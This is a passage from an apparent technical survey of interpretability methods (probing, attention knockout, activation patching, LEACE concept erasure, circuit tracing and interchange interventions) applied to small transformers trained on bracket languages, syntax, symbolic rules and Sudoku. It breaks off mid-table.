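The transformers have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head each. The residual stream is 16, 32 or 64 numbers wide, which gives networks of about 15,000 to 135,000 parameters. Sharma and colleagues trained them on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). The main score is long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after the brackets they close. On new strings the networks scored between 98.2% and 100%. Four more networks of width 64, trained on harder versions with up to 40 bracket types and a depth of up to 18, all scored above 99.8%.

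The probes took the final residual stream, after layer 1, as input. One was a linear model that predicted depth. In the width-64 base network, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44% of the variation in depth. The equivalent probe in the harder networks explained between 71% and 89%.

Distance was much harder to read, with a correlation of 0.35 and larger errors than always guessing the average would give. The probe was trained to reproduce the distance between two positions in the tree that the nested brackets form, which differs from the distance in the table above. In that tree, an opening bracket is always close to its partner, however many tokens separate them.

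Of the three signals that Sharma and colleagues call "strongly decodable", only the stack top clearly fits that description. A probe on the final stream identified the stack top's bracket type with 100% accuracy, including on strings longer or deeper than those used to fit the probe. The correlations for depth and distance fell to between 0.18 and 0.38 on such strings.

The stack top is also visible in the attention weights. In layer 0, attention is spread over many positions. In layer 1 of the width-64 base networks, the head puts about 98% or more of its attention on the stack top, compared with 1.3% if it attended equally to every position. This pattern was already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

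### Removing directions and blocking links

Sharma and colleagues tested depth and distance by projecting the probes' directions out of the residual stream. Removing depth did not affect accuracy in the harder networks. For distance, they removed between 2 and 64 directions from the width-64 base network and compared the loss in long-distance accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

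| Directions removed | Loss from distance directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing all 64 directions deletes the whole stream, so that comparison is uninformative. For 16 and 32 directions, the standard deviations are about 45 points, nearly as large as they could be for those averages. Removing the directions must therefore have had almost no effect in some runs and destroyed most of the behaviour in others.

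For the stack top, the researchers blocked the layer-1 attention link to that bracket. Their main text describes this as "zeroing the attention score" before the softmax, which would not fully block the link. The appendix instead specifies attention knockout, which sets the score to minus infinity.

Across the four harder networks, blocking this one link reduced long-distance accuracy by an average of 96.7 points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. The remaining accuracy works out at 4.6% in the network with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18, where guessing the type at random would give 5%. It is 3.3% in the network with 30 types, the same as guessing, and 2.2% and 2.7% in the two networks with 40 types, where guessing would give 2.5%. The networks had therefore lost essentially all information about which bracket to close.

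Cutting a random link is a lenient control because the stack top gets about 98% of the attention, and cutting any one of the links that share the remaining 2% changes very little. Cutting the main link also multiplies the weights of the others by about 50, but this hardly matters here, because a network with only one route to the bracket type would fall to chance with or without that increase.

### Activation patching

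The knockout shows that the link is necessary, but it doesn't show when the network has the information needed for its prediction. To find out, Sharma and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They copied a valid string and changed the type of one opening bracket in the copy. In the example above, they might change the "{" at position 4 to "(", so that the network would predict ")" instead of "}". They kept only the pairs in which the alteration changed the prediction to one that was wrong for the original string.

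They then ran the altered string and replaced ("patched") the stream vector at one position with the vector from the original run. They did this at five stages: after the embedding, and after the attention and the MLP in each layer. At the position where the network predicts the closing bracket, patching before layer-1 attention did not restore the original answer at all, while patching immediately after that attention step restored it completely. Patching nearby positions after layer 1 had a negligible effect.

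The appendix acknowledges that the complete recovery was guaranteed. After layer-1 attention, no component carries information between positions, so a position with its original vector must produce its original output. The failure to recover at earlier stages is the informative result, because it shows that layer 0 had not yet brought the decisive information about the bracket's type to that position, so layer-1 attention must do so.

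This experiment provides no evidence about depth or distance, because changing a bracket's type changes neither. The depth probe's accuracy did not change on the altered strings.

### Whether the network uses depth

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks encode depth but do "not use it for prediction". Their results support a narrower claim, that the networks do not need the removed directions in the final stream to choose the right type of closing bracket.

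This is partly because long-distance accuracy covers only positions where a closing bracket comes next, and the correct type depends only on the top of the stack. A network that no longer tracked depth might end strings too early or open an eleventh bracket when only ten are allowed, but neither mistake would lower the score.

In a related language, Shuffle-k, the score does depend on depth. Brackets of k types may cross, so "( [ ) ]" is valid, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever a bracket of its type is open. A network therefore has to track a separate depth for each type. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) found that probes could read these depths. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) then tested whether the depths affect the output. Singh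 trained a one-layer transformer to list every valid next token and removed a single depth direction from its final stream.

With six bracket types, the share of strings on which every list was correct fell from 100% to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This score is harsh because a network that is right at 95% of positions, with independent errors, would get only 8% of 50-token strings entirely right. The share of correct positions fell less steeply. Even so, Singh removed a direction at the same stage that Sharma and colleagues had probed and got the opposite result, as one would expect if the difference lies in the task.

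Another weakness is that removing a direction may not remove the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this by training a new probe after each removal. He used a four-layer transformer that outputs the current depth of a string with two bracket types. Removing the probe's direction lowered the network's accuracy by about a third, but a new probe could still read depth perfectly. Deleting 32 of the stream's 128 dimensions with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removed 83% of the network's accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%.

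Jiang's results on parity, the task of tracking whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of 1s, show more directly how a null result can mislead. His networks lost less than 5% of their above-chance accuracy when he removed one direction. The transformer lost 94.5% when he removed nearly 100 directions, but only 0.1% when he removed random ones instead. A researcher who removed only one direction would have concluded that the network did not use the parity it was trained to output.

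Sharma and colleagues removed a stack-top direction from the residual stream, and accuracy fell far less than when they blocked the attention link. They take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. That cannot be right as stated, because the network computes its output from the final residual stream vector, which must therefore contain the type of the correct closing bracket. Restoring this vector in the patching experiment also restored the answer. Removing one direction probably left most of the type information in place, since separating 20 types can take up to 19 directions. If this method can miss a variable that the network certainly uses, its null result for depth is weak evidence that the network does not use depth.

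### How depth could direct attention

The final stream is also a late place to look, because layer-1 attention has already found the stack top by then and could well have needed depth to do so. The stack top is the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In the example, the depth after position 6 is 2. The opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 both have depth 2, so the later one, "{", is the stack top. A two-layer transformer could count depth in layer 0 and use it in layer 1 to attend to the right bracket.

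The broad attention in layer 0 fits this account, because a head that attends to the whole string can compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. In Jiang's depth-counting transformer, all four heads in the first layer attended in almost the same broad pattern, and the MLP then extracted the depth. Sharma and colleagues did not train their networks to output depth, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

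An experiment in the researchers' appendix gives more direct support. An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. Both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, so the researchers could work out which query and key directions correspond to the directions their probes had found. They removed those query and key directions and recomputed the attention weights.

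Removing 8 directions reduced the share of attention on the stack top by 78 points, removing 16 reduced it by 82, and removing 32 reduced it by 89. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping these directions and deleting everything else was also harmful, so the head needs other information. The appendix therefore describes the probe-aligned directions as necessary but not sufficient for routing attention.

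This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that the decoded directions have little causal role. Directions that can be removed from the final stream without effect may still be essential a step earlier, when the network computes where attention goes. "Decodable but not used" may be accurate for the final stream, but it is too strong for the whole network.

The appendix experiment does not prove the opposite, though, because Sharma and colleagues report no random control for it. In their other results, removing 8 random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 48.5 points, so removing random directions from the queries and keys might disrupt attention just as badly. A better test would remove depth between the two layers until a new probe could no longer decode it, then compare the effect on attention with that of removing suitable random directions.

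### Why random directions did more harm

Removing random directions did much more damage than removing the ones the distance probe had found, probably because random directions overlap with everything in the stream. In a 64-dimensional space, 8 random directions contain on average an eighth of the squared length of any vector, including those that distinguish bracket types. The network has to distinguish 20 types, so even a partial loss can cause it to mix them up. Training pushes a distance probe to ignore bracket type, which is mostly noise for predicting distance, so removing the probe's directions may leave the type signal largely intact.

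The probe's directions may also be ones along which the stream hardly varies. A large probe weight can turn a small variation into a usable prediction, but deleting that variation changes the stream very little. Jiang found several cases in larger pretrained networks where removing a probe's directions did no more harm than removing random ones. This was true for parity in 10 of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a language model he fine-tuned for the task.

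Jiang's remedy is to choose random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Without that control, the comparison in the bracket experiment does not show that distance is irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues argue that the comparison rules out a distance code spread over many dimensions, because removing 32 of the probe's directions does less harm than removing 32 random ones. But removing the probe's 32 directions still lowered performance by 45.8 points on average. That loss could come from distance, bracket type or both, and comparing it with the loss from random directions cannot separate them.

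### Subject-verb agreement

To see whether the findings extend beyond brackets, Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on English sentences built from a template. Each sentence has a subject followed by up to three phrases containing other nouns, as in "the report about the paintings near the doors". A special token at the end prompts the network to choose a singular or plural verb. The researchers chose singular or plural independently for each noun, so the extra nouns give no clue to the correct verb. Across four training runs, accuracy was 99.2% to 99.4% regardless of the number of extra nouns.

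In three of the runs, blocking the layer-1 link from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy by about 50 points, to the level of guessing between two options. In the fourth run (seed 22), cutting this link did not reduce accuracy to chance, because part of the information about the subject travelled through layer-0 attention. When the researchers cut the links in both layers together, performance collapsed.

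The paper says the joint result confirms that the mechanism is concentrated in a single attention layer, but for seed 22 the result suggests that two layers both carry the information. The result for the other three seeds still clearly replicates the knockout.

Much less evidence supports the claim that these networks also contain variables that a probe can read but the networks do not use. One probe could read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, but the network plainly needs that variable. Another could read the number of extra nouns in familiar kinds of sentence but failed badly on unfamiliar ones. That result measures only the probe's performance, so it does not show how removing the count from the network would affect the verb.

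### Different solutions to the same task

One additional training run was an exception, reaching similar long-distance accuracy with a specialised attention pattern in layer 0 instead of layer 1. It is not obvious how this network works, because attention scores in layer 0 depend only on the two tokens and their positions, so they cannot reflect whether a bracket between them has already closed. Sharma and colleagues leave the question open.

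In *Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues proved that two-layer transformers can solve the bounded Dyck language, which limits nesting depth, using many different attention patterns. A head can even attend equally to every earlier bracket, provided that the contributions of each matched pair cancel out. Only the unclosed brackets then affect the prediction, so inserting a complete pair such as "[ ]" leaves it unchanged, as the rules require. In their experiments, ordinary training also led to very different solutions. A network can therefore match brackets perfectly even if its attention map looks nothing like a stack, and inspecting one head or one weight matrix can mislead.

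The design of the 2026 study partly addresses this warning. Sharma and colleagues blocked the link shown in the layer-1 attention map instead of relying on the map's appearance. Accuracy fell to chance, so the attention pattern is part of how those networks do the task. They found the exceptions by repeating the experiment on harder versions of the task and with other seeds.

Their separate cuts are still open to the objection that Wen and colleagues raise against studying parts in isolation. The network might not need depth in the final stream but still need it between the layers, and a test at one location would miss that. The agreement network with seed 22 shows the same problem in an attention link. A researcher who cut only layer 1 would have underestimated how much that network relies on attention to the subject.

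## Syntax and rule combination in transformers trained from scratch

Erasing a concept from every layer is less likely to miss one of its uses than erasing it at a single point. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) erased grammatical information from every layer. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) instead traced one circuit head by head, then edited the signal at a single point in it. Both studies concern compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

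### Prepositional phrases in new places

Kumon and Yanaka trained transformers on English-to-Japanese translation and on semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula that represents its meaning. The transformers had an encoder, which reads the whole input sentence, and a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. The decoder gets information about the input through cross-attention, in which its positions attend to the encoder's. The encoder and decoder each had three layers with four attention heads.

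In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The researchers then tested sentences in which the phrase modifies an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). A network with a general rule for attaching these phrases to nouns should handle both.

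A pretrained language model's training data would already contain many such sentences, so its success would not show generalization. Kumon and Yanaka instead trained transformers from scratch on 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar. The grammar gives each sentence one correct output, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched that output exactly.

To find a sub-network that generalizes, they trained masks over individual weights on some examples of the new pattern, then tested the masked network on other examples. The masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

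| Task | Network | Familiar patterns | Phrase in indirect object | Phrase in subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole network | 99.9% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Indirect-object sub-network | 99.8% | 91.4% | – |
| Translation | Subject sub-network | 96.5% | – | 57.0% |
| Parsing | Whole network | 99.8% | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Parsing | Indirect-object sub-network | 94.3% | 91.2% | – |
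| Parsing | Subject sub-network | 98.3% | – | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained network already implements a method for the new patterns, which the rest of the network obscures. The evidence that the method was already there is not that strong, because the search for this sub-network used gradient descent on correct answers to the new pattern, exactly the kind of example the researchers had kept out of training. They cite earlier work showing that masks can learn little of a task by themselves. But the whole translation network never got a subject sentence right, so some of the sub-network's 57% accuracy on these sentences may come from the search. The paper does not report a baseline from running the same search on an untrained network.

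### LEACE and concept scrubbing

Kumon and Yanaka next tested whether the networks and sub-networks depend on syntax. They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It relies on a mathematical fact: a linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the average activation differs between the concept's classes. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For an activation h with average μ, the formula is

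h' = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ).

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary by the same amount in every direction and no two directions are correlated. In this rescaled space, P selects the directions along which the class averages differ. The formula removes the part of h that lies along those directions, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Without W, this would be the ordinary formula for setting a direction to its average. The rescaling minimizes the average squared change.

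Belrose and colleagues also devised concept scrubbing, which extends LEACE to a whole network. The researcher applies LEACE to the first layer's output, passes the altered activations to the second layer, and repeats this for each later layer. If a layer reconstructs the concept from what remains, the next application removes it again.

LEACE needs labels for the concept it erases. Kumon and Yanaka labeled 9,000 generated sentences for two kinds of syntactic structure. Constituency labels mark the words where phrases begin and end, and dependency labels give each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

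### Accuracy after removing syntax

On sentences with a phrase in the indirect object, the whole network was 47.0% accurate in translation and 55.3% accurate in parsing, and its accuracy fell steeply when the researchers erased either kind of syntax. The sub-networks' accuracy fell from above 91% to almost zero, except when the researchers erased dependency in translation. The same was true of the sub-networks for subjects.

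Kumon and Yanaka also erased narrower concepts, including constituency for prepositional phrases that modify indirect objects, with all other phrase boundaries left unlabelled. A sub-network that attached these phrases by a grammatical rule should then fail completely. But the sub-network still got about 10% to 40% of the sentences right, according to the Japanese version of their paper, *構成的汎化における Transformerの内部機序の分析* (2025). They conclude that it combines a compositional method with a non-compositional one, by which they mean any method that doesn't use these syntactic features.

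They repeated the erasures on copies of the translation network saved during training. After about 200 of the 500 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy after erasure hardly changed, while the intact sub-network kept improving. They interpret this to mean that the network learned the non-compositional method early, kept it, and gradually added one based on syntax.

Accuracy may also have survived because the narrow concept was still present in a form that LEACE does not remove. "This phrase modifies an indirect object" combines the presence of a phrase boundary with the grammatical role of the noun. LEACE guarantees only that a linear probe cannot read this combination. A nonlinear MLP might recompute it from the remaining information and use it before the next erasure.

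Kumon and Yanaka argue that nonlinear traces must be negligible, because after almost every erasure a new probe on the encoder's final layer labelled every word correctly in 0% of the sentences. That probe was linear, so it could not have detected such traces. The score is also strict, since one wrong label makes the whole sentence wrong. The highest score, 9.7%, came after all dependency labels were removed. The sub-networks that kept working after all syntax was erased had also lost dependency, so that erasure may have been incomplete. Accuracy usually fell almost to zero when the researchers erased all syntax, which is better evidence against nonlinear traces but does not rule them out for the narrower concept.

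Two other results are harder to explain as incomplete erasure or general damage. In the subject pattern, erasing constituency for phrases that modify direct objects raised the sub-networks' accuracy, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the sub-networks had overfitted to the position in which these phrases appeared during training. General damage would be unlikely to improve the output, so the erasure probably affected something specific. Erasing constituency for phrases that modify subjects, by contrast, did almost as much harm as erasing all of it.

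The researchers also changed the training data, adding sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who smiled", modify direct and indirect objects. These clauses show the network that an indirect object can have a modifier, but they don't include the prepositional phrases used in the test. The whole network's accuracy on indirect objects improved by about 40% in both tasks. But after the researchers erased the network's information about the syntax of phrases modifying indirect objects, it did only slightly better than a network trained without the extra sentences, so most of the gain depended on that information.

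### A circuit for applying a new rule

Tang and colleagues studied a smaller encoder–decoder transformer, with two layers in each half and eight heads per layer, on a task with invented symbols. Each prompt contains a question and the rules needed to answer it. For example, the question might be "A S B", with these rules:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The last rule defines the function S by example. S outputs the colour of the symbol after it, then the colour of the symbol before it, then the first colour again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". Rules change from prompt to prompt, and the 2,000 test prompts used combinations of rules that did not appear in the 10,000 training prompts. The network answered 94% of the test prompts correctly.

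Tang and colleagues found that the network solves the task by tracking positions. In "B S D", B is first and D is third, so "pink blue pink" corresponds to "third, first, third". In "A S B", A is first and B is third, so the same pattern gives "blue red blue". The table shows the heads that produce the first "blue".

| Step | Head | What attends to what | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
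| Unbind | Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval heads | "pink" in the definition of S attends to D and to S | This "pink" stands for the third position |
| Rebind | Question-broadcast head | B in the rules attends to B in the question | B is third in the question |
| Rebind | Primitive-pairing head | "blue" attends to B | "blue" belongs to the third position |
| Produce | Scanner head | The decoder's start token attends to the first "pink" in the definition | The next colour should come from the third position |
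| Produce | Output head | The start token attends to the colour marked as third | Output "blue" |

The decoder then repeats the last two steps for the second colour in the definition. Unbinding takes two heads because a position in the whole prompt does not determine a position within "B S D". The researchers hypothesise that the network finds the relative position by comparing the location of D with that of S.

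### Isolating the heads

Working backwards from the answer, Tang and colleagues measured how much each decoder head adds directly to the score of the correct colour, and one head contributed the most. For the first three colours of an answer, this output head attended most, more than 90% of the time, to the colour that the network was about to produce.

Tang and colleagues traced the output head's queries and keys separately with path patching, a form of ablation that changes the signal along one path while holding the others at their saved values. The keys come from the rules in the encoder and carry each colour's position in the question. To find the source of the keys, they mean-ablated the paths from all encoder heads but one and checked whether the output head still attended to the right colour. This "keep-only-one-head" test works even when several heads carry copies of the same information.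 They used it to identify the primitive-pairing head, and in a further step they identified the question-broadcast head upstream of it.

The same test failed for the queries, which carry the position the next colour should come from. No single encoder head was enough, because the network needs the locations of both the symbol and the function. The researchers instead ablated one head at a time, and the primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval heads had the largest effects.

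Further ablations confirmed what information the heads carry. Before ablation, the activations formed separate clusters for the first and third positions. Removing the question-broadcast head and a similar head together destroyed the clusters in the primitive-pairing head's output. On the query side, keeping only the two retrieval heads in the encoder preserved the clusters, and removing either retrieval head disrupted them.

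None of these ablations shows that the circuit is necessary for the answer. Removing any single head from the full network did not significantly reduce its accuracy, because other heads perform similar functions. Tang and colleagues call the circuit "minimal sufficient", but their evidence for sufficiency is mainly that the output head still attends to the right colour. This is a narrower result than showing that the network still answers correctly with everything else removed. They also left out the MLPs because earlier research had found them less important in related tasks.

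### Steering the output

If the circuit works as described, swapping the positions of A and B should make the network swap their colours. Tang and colleagues made this swap in the signal that the question-broadcast head passes on, and kept the output head's queries at their normal values. In the example, "red" would now carry the third position, so the output head should select "red" instead of "blue".

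The head's attention moved to the swapped colour as predicted. The original colours' scores fell and the swapped colours' scores rose. Shuffling the position signals at random produced neither pattern, so the result depended on which positions the researchers exchanged, not just on the activations being unusual. This is strong evidence that the output head uses position in the way Tang and colleagues describe.

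The effect on the answers was much weaker, with accuracy falling only from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways, including two other decoder heads that also contribute to the answer. The circuit does contribute, but the network can often answer correctly without it.

The researchers found a similar circuit in a second network with three layers in each half and four heads per layer, where one head did the work of both the primitive-pairing and primitive-retrieval heads. The original network applies rules to new symbols, but only in the format it was trained on. Its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers wrote the function symbol first, as in "S A B".

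### Erasing a concept and cutting a route

Kumon and Yanaka's method tests whether a network needs a concept. If accuracy stays high after concept scrubbing, the network can do the task without any linearly readable form of the concept in the erased activations. This null result is much more informative than one from erasing the concept at a single layer. If accuracy falls, the researcher still does not know which heads used the concept or what they did with it. Kumon and Yanaka can say that their networks depend on phrase boundaries, but not how a boundary in the English sentence leads to a particular Japanese word.

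Cutting or editing a circuit gives the missing detail, but the results are less general. Tang and colleagues can identify which head carries a symbol's position and where that information goes next. But backup routes that use the same concept can hide the effect of a cut, as in their single-head ablations. Erasing each symbol's position in the question from every layer would also disable the backup heads, if they rely on the same information. This could show whether the answers that survived the swap came from other heads using position or from a different method.

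### The objection about correlated information

When two properties often occur together in the data, erasing one may remove part of the other. Cutting a circuit is less prone to this problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined it in image-processing networks in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 11% of those without a tube. Erasing information about the tube therefore also removes information about the diagnosis.

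The mathematics shows how this happens. Let Z be the concept to erase (the tube) and T the correlated property (the diagnosis), each equal to 0 or 1. LEACE uses the covariance between the activation h and Z to choose what to remove, and that covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(h, Z) = [(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of inputs with T = 1, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark inputs with T = 0 and T = 1. Within each group, c is the covariance between h and Z, ρ is the share with Z = 1, and μ is the average activation. The part in square brackets is information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The rest comes from the diagnosis alone. If the network contained no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies, c₀ and c₁ would be zero, but the rest would remain, and LEACE would erase the direction that separates the diagnoses.

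He and colleagues prove that ordinary erasure cannot avoid the problem when T and Z are associated. Making Z unreadable by linear probes across the whole dataset must then either destroy the linear signal for T or leave Z linearly readable among inputs with the same T. An erasure can also remove some of the signal for T while leaving some of Z readable.

The objection applies to the syntax experiment. A prepositional phrase begins with a preposition, so erasing information about where phrases start may also erase information about which words are prepositions. The translation could then fail because the network has lost information about the preposition, even if it doesn't use phrase structure.

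To check whether erasure also damaged other information, Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear classifier to translate individual content words from the encoder's final layer, a task that doesn't require syntax. For the whole network, the classifier translated all the content words correctly in 90.1% of sentences before erasure, 88.8% after constituency was erased and 90.0% after dependency was erased. The largest drop was from 88.0% to 81.2%, in the sub-network for subjects. Drops of this size cannot explain a fall to almost zero.

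But this check omits function words, the words most closely tied to syntax. In BERT, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that using LEACE to remove broad word classes, such as noun and determiner, did not reduce accuracy on nouns or verbs. Accuracy on determiners, which include "the" and "a", fell from 88% to 21%, a drop that a test on content words alone would have missed. There are so few determiners that losing the class is nearly the same as losing the word.

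Removing an equal number of random directions would not answer the objection, because random directions have no special connection with prepositions. Restoring the correct phrase labels after erasure, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, is more useful, but a label that marks the start of a phrase also restores some information about where the prepositions are. A recovery in accuracy would therefore not fully separate the effect of phrase information from that of preposition information. Kumon and Yanaka report neither control.

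The most direct solution is to hold the correlated property fixed. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that removes only the differences in Z among inputs with the same value of T. On the chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the accuracy in linear diagnosis that ordinary LEACE had lost. Information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of the level left by ordinary LEACE.

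This method needs examples of every combination of the two properties, so it cannot separate prepositions from the starts of prepositional phrases. It could work for the narrower concept, because the phrase "in the room" can modify either a direct or an indirect object. A researcher could erase the difference between these two uses while keeping the words the same. If accuracy on indirect objects still fell, the loss of the preposition itself could not be the reason.

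A researcher would also have to verify that the erasure spared the other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The verb depends on the number of the subject ("boy"), and the number of the nearer noun ("keys") should not matter. The two numbers are correlated in ordinary text, so a probe trained to read one may partly rely on the other. The researchers therefore selected sentences in which the numbers were independent, trained separate validation probes on them, and measured how much each intervention on the subject's number changed the probes' predictions of the nearer noun's number. Every method they tested traded off removing the target fully against sparing the other property. They did not test LEACE, but the same check would suit the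 syntax experiment, where researchers can use the grammar to generate as many such sentences as they need.

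## Replacing a concept instead of deleting it

If erasing only the subject's number leaves a network choosing between "has" and "have" at chance, the network must have used that information, but the experiment does not show how. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this limit precise by describing an ablation experiment as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the researcher has erased the concept. The model gives the network's usual output when the switch is off and the degraded output that the researcher expects when it is on. No variable in this model takes the values "singular" and "plural", so the model cannot express the claim that a plural subject leads to "have".

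Deletion can also put a network into a state that no input produces, as zero ablation often does. Replacing the concept's value with one from another input reduces this problem and allows a more specific prediction. If the researcher inserts the representation of a plural subject while the network processes a singular one, the network should switch from "has" to "have" instead of choosing between them at chance.

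### How an interchange intervention works

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. As in activation patching, the researcher copies part of the model's activity from a run on the source into a run on the base, in this case the part thought to represent the concept. The researcher must also predict what the new output should be, whereas resample ablation usually measures only how much the output gets worse.

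Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same. If the base input is a pair of squares and a pair of triangles, both pairs match, so the output is "true".

If the first pair in the source is a square and a triangle, inserting the result of comparing them should change the output to "false". If the pair is two pentagons, the output should stay "true", even though the shapes differ from those in the base. In a deletion experiment, we could predict only that the network would make more mistakes.

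Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A high score can mislead if many swaps call for no change, because a network unaffected by the inserted signal would pass those. Swaps that should change the output therefore show whether the representation has any effect, while the others show whether it responds only to the proposed variable.

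Researchers can also replace the signal along a single direction v of length 1:

h' = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v.

If h is (3, 4), h_source is (7, 1) and v is (1, 0), then h' is (7, 4). Deleting the direction would give (0, 4).

The network does produce the value 7, but it may never produce the combination (7, 4). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this problem with activations that fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any region except a box aligned with the axes. Replacement therefore reduces the risk of unnatural states but does not remove it.

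### Swapping objects between boards

*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) applied the method to transformers that fill in hidden squares on a board. The networks had three layers with two heads each, and each square's vector had 64 numbers. Each object was a fixed three-by-three pattern of tokens on a uniform background. The ten objects were built from the same set of ten tokens, so the network could not identify an object from a single token. To fill in a hidden square, it had to work out the object and the square's position within it.

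Probes could read the object from its visible tokens almost perfectly after the first attention step. To test whether the network used this information, Ferry and colleagues made pairs of boards with the same layout, one containing object A and the other object B, and hid the same square in both. They ran the network on both boards, paused at a chosen stage, swapped part of the hidden square's vector between the two runs, and let both runs finish.

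The swap counted as successful if the network gave a probability close to 1 to B's token on the board that showed A, and to A's token on the board that showed B. This criterion is demanding because the vocabulary contains 21 tokens, and merely disrupting the network's activity would be unlikely to make it favor the one that fits the other object.

Ferry and colleagues ranked the 64 numbers in the vector by how much a probe relied on them to tell A from B. In two examples from just after the last attention step, swapping the top 10 to 20 was enough to switch the answer. With numbers chosen at random, it took about 40 on average. They also swapped directions, which can combine many of the 64 numbers. Where a swap could switch the answer at all, a single direction was often enough to make B's token more likely than not.

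A simpler explanation for such a result is that the vector from board B may already contain the identity of the missing token by this stage. Copying part of that vector could then transfer the finished answer, and the network would output B's token without using any information about objects.

To test whether the replacement vector worked only because it already carried the answer token, Ferry and colleagues used a prototype, the average vector over many tokens of object B. The average mixes tokens from all nine positions, so it cannot specify which one belongs in the hidden square. The network has to combine "object B" with the square's position to get the answer. The prototype might still favour a token that appears several times in B, but that would help only at some positions. With prototypes, the effect was slightly smaller and the overall pattern was the same. Swapping information about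 token identity had little effect around the last attention step and became important only after the last MLP. This also suggests that the network had not yet settled on a token when the object swap worked.

The swaps also showed when the network used the information. Changing one square's vector in an early layer had a weak effect, while changing the vectors of all the object's tokens had a much larger one. When only one vector was changed, later attention steps apparently restored the original object from the intact tokens. After the last attention step, changing all the vectors had no more effect than changing one.

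The researchers found a clearer mismatch between what probes could read and what the network used when they tested composite objects, each made of four smaller ones. They hid one of the four completely and replaced the composite's representation with the prototype of another composite. When they did this after the second attention step, the network filled the gap as if it belonged to the other composite. At later stages, probes could still identify the composite on the board, but replacing its representation had almost no effect.

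### Overwriting rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Sudoku, a digit can go in a cell only if it is not already in the cell's row, column or three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with about 43 million parameters on step-by-step solutions. Each token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

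Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. Kniazev and Fijalkow then trained 243 probes to detect whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. These probes were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The network appears to store the board in the form the rules require, which differs from how a person sees it.

For the causal test, they collected 300 boards on which the network was about to place a digit d in some cell, along with the same boards after that move. Let x₁ be the residual stream vector before the move and x₂ the vector after it. The researchers overwrote three directions in x₁:

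x' = x₁ + Σ (w_S · x₂ − w_S · x₁)w_S.

The sum runs over the cell's row, column and box, and w_S is the unit-length probe direction for "d is present in S". The edit should make the network treat d as already present in all three, so the score for placing d in the cell should fall. In general, the formula reproduces the values from x₂ exactly only if the three directions are perpendicular.

When Kniazev and Fijalkow made the edit at the most sensitive layer, the score fell by almost 25 from an average of 16.8. They conclude that the network uses the directions, because its top prediction changed in 99% of cases. But their appendix shows that this happened at nearly every layer. The results below group the layers, which the appendix numbers L0 to L7.

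| Layers | Fall in the score for the original move | Top prediction changed | New top prediction is a legal move |
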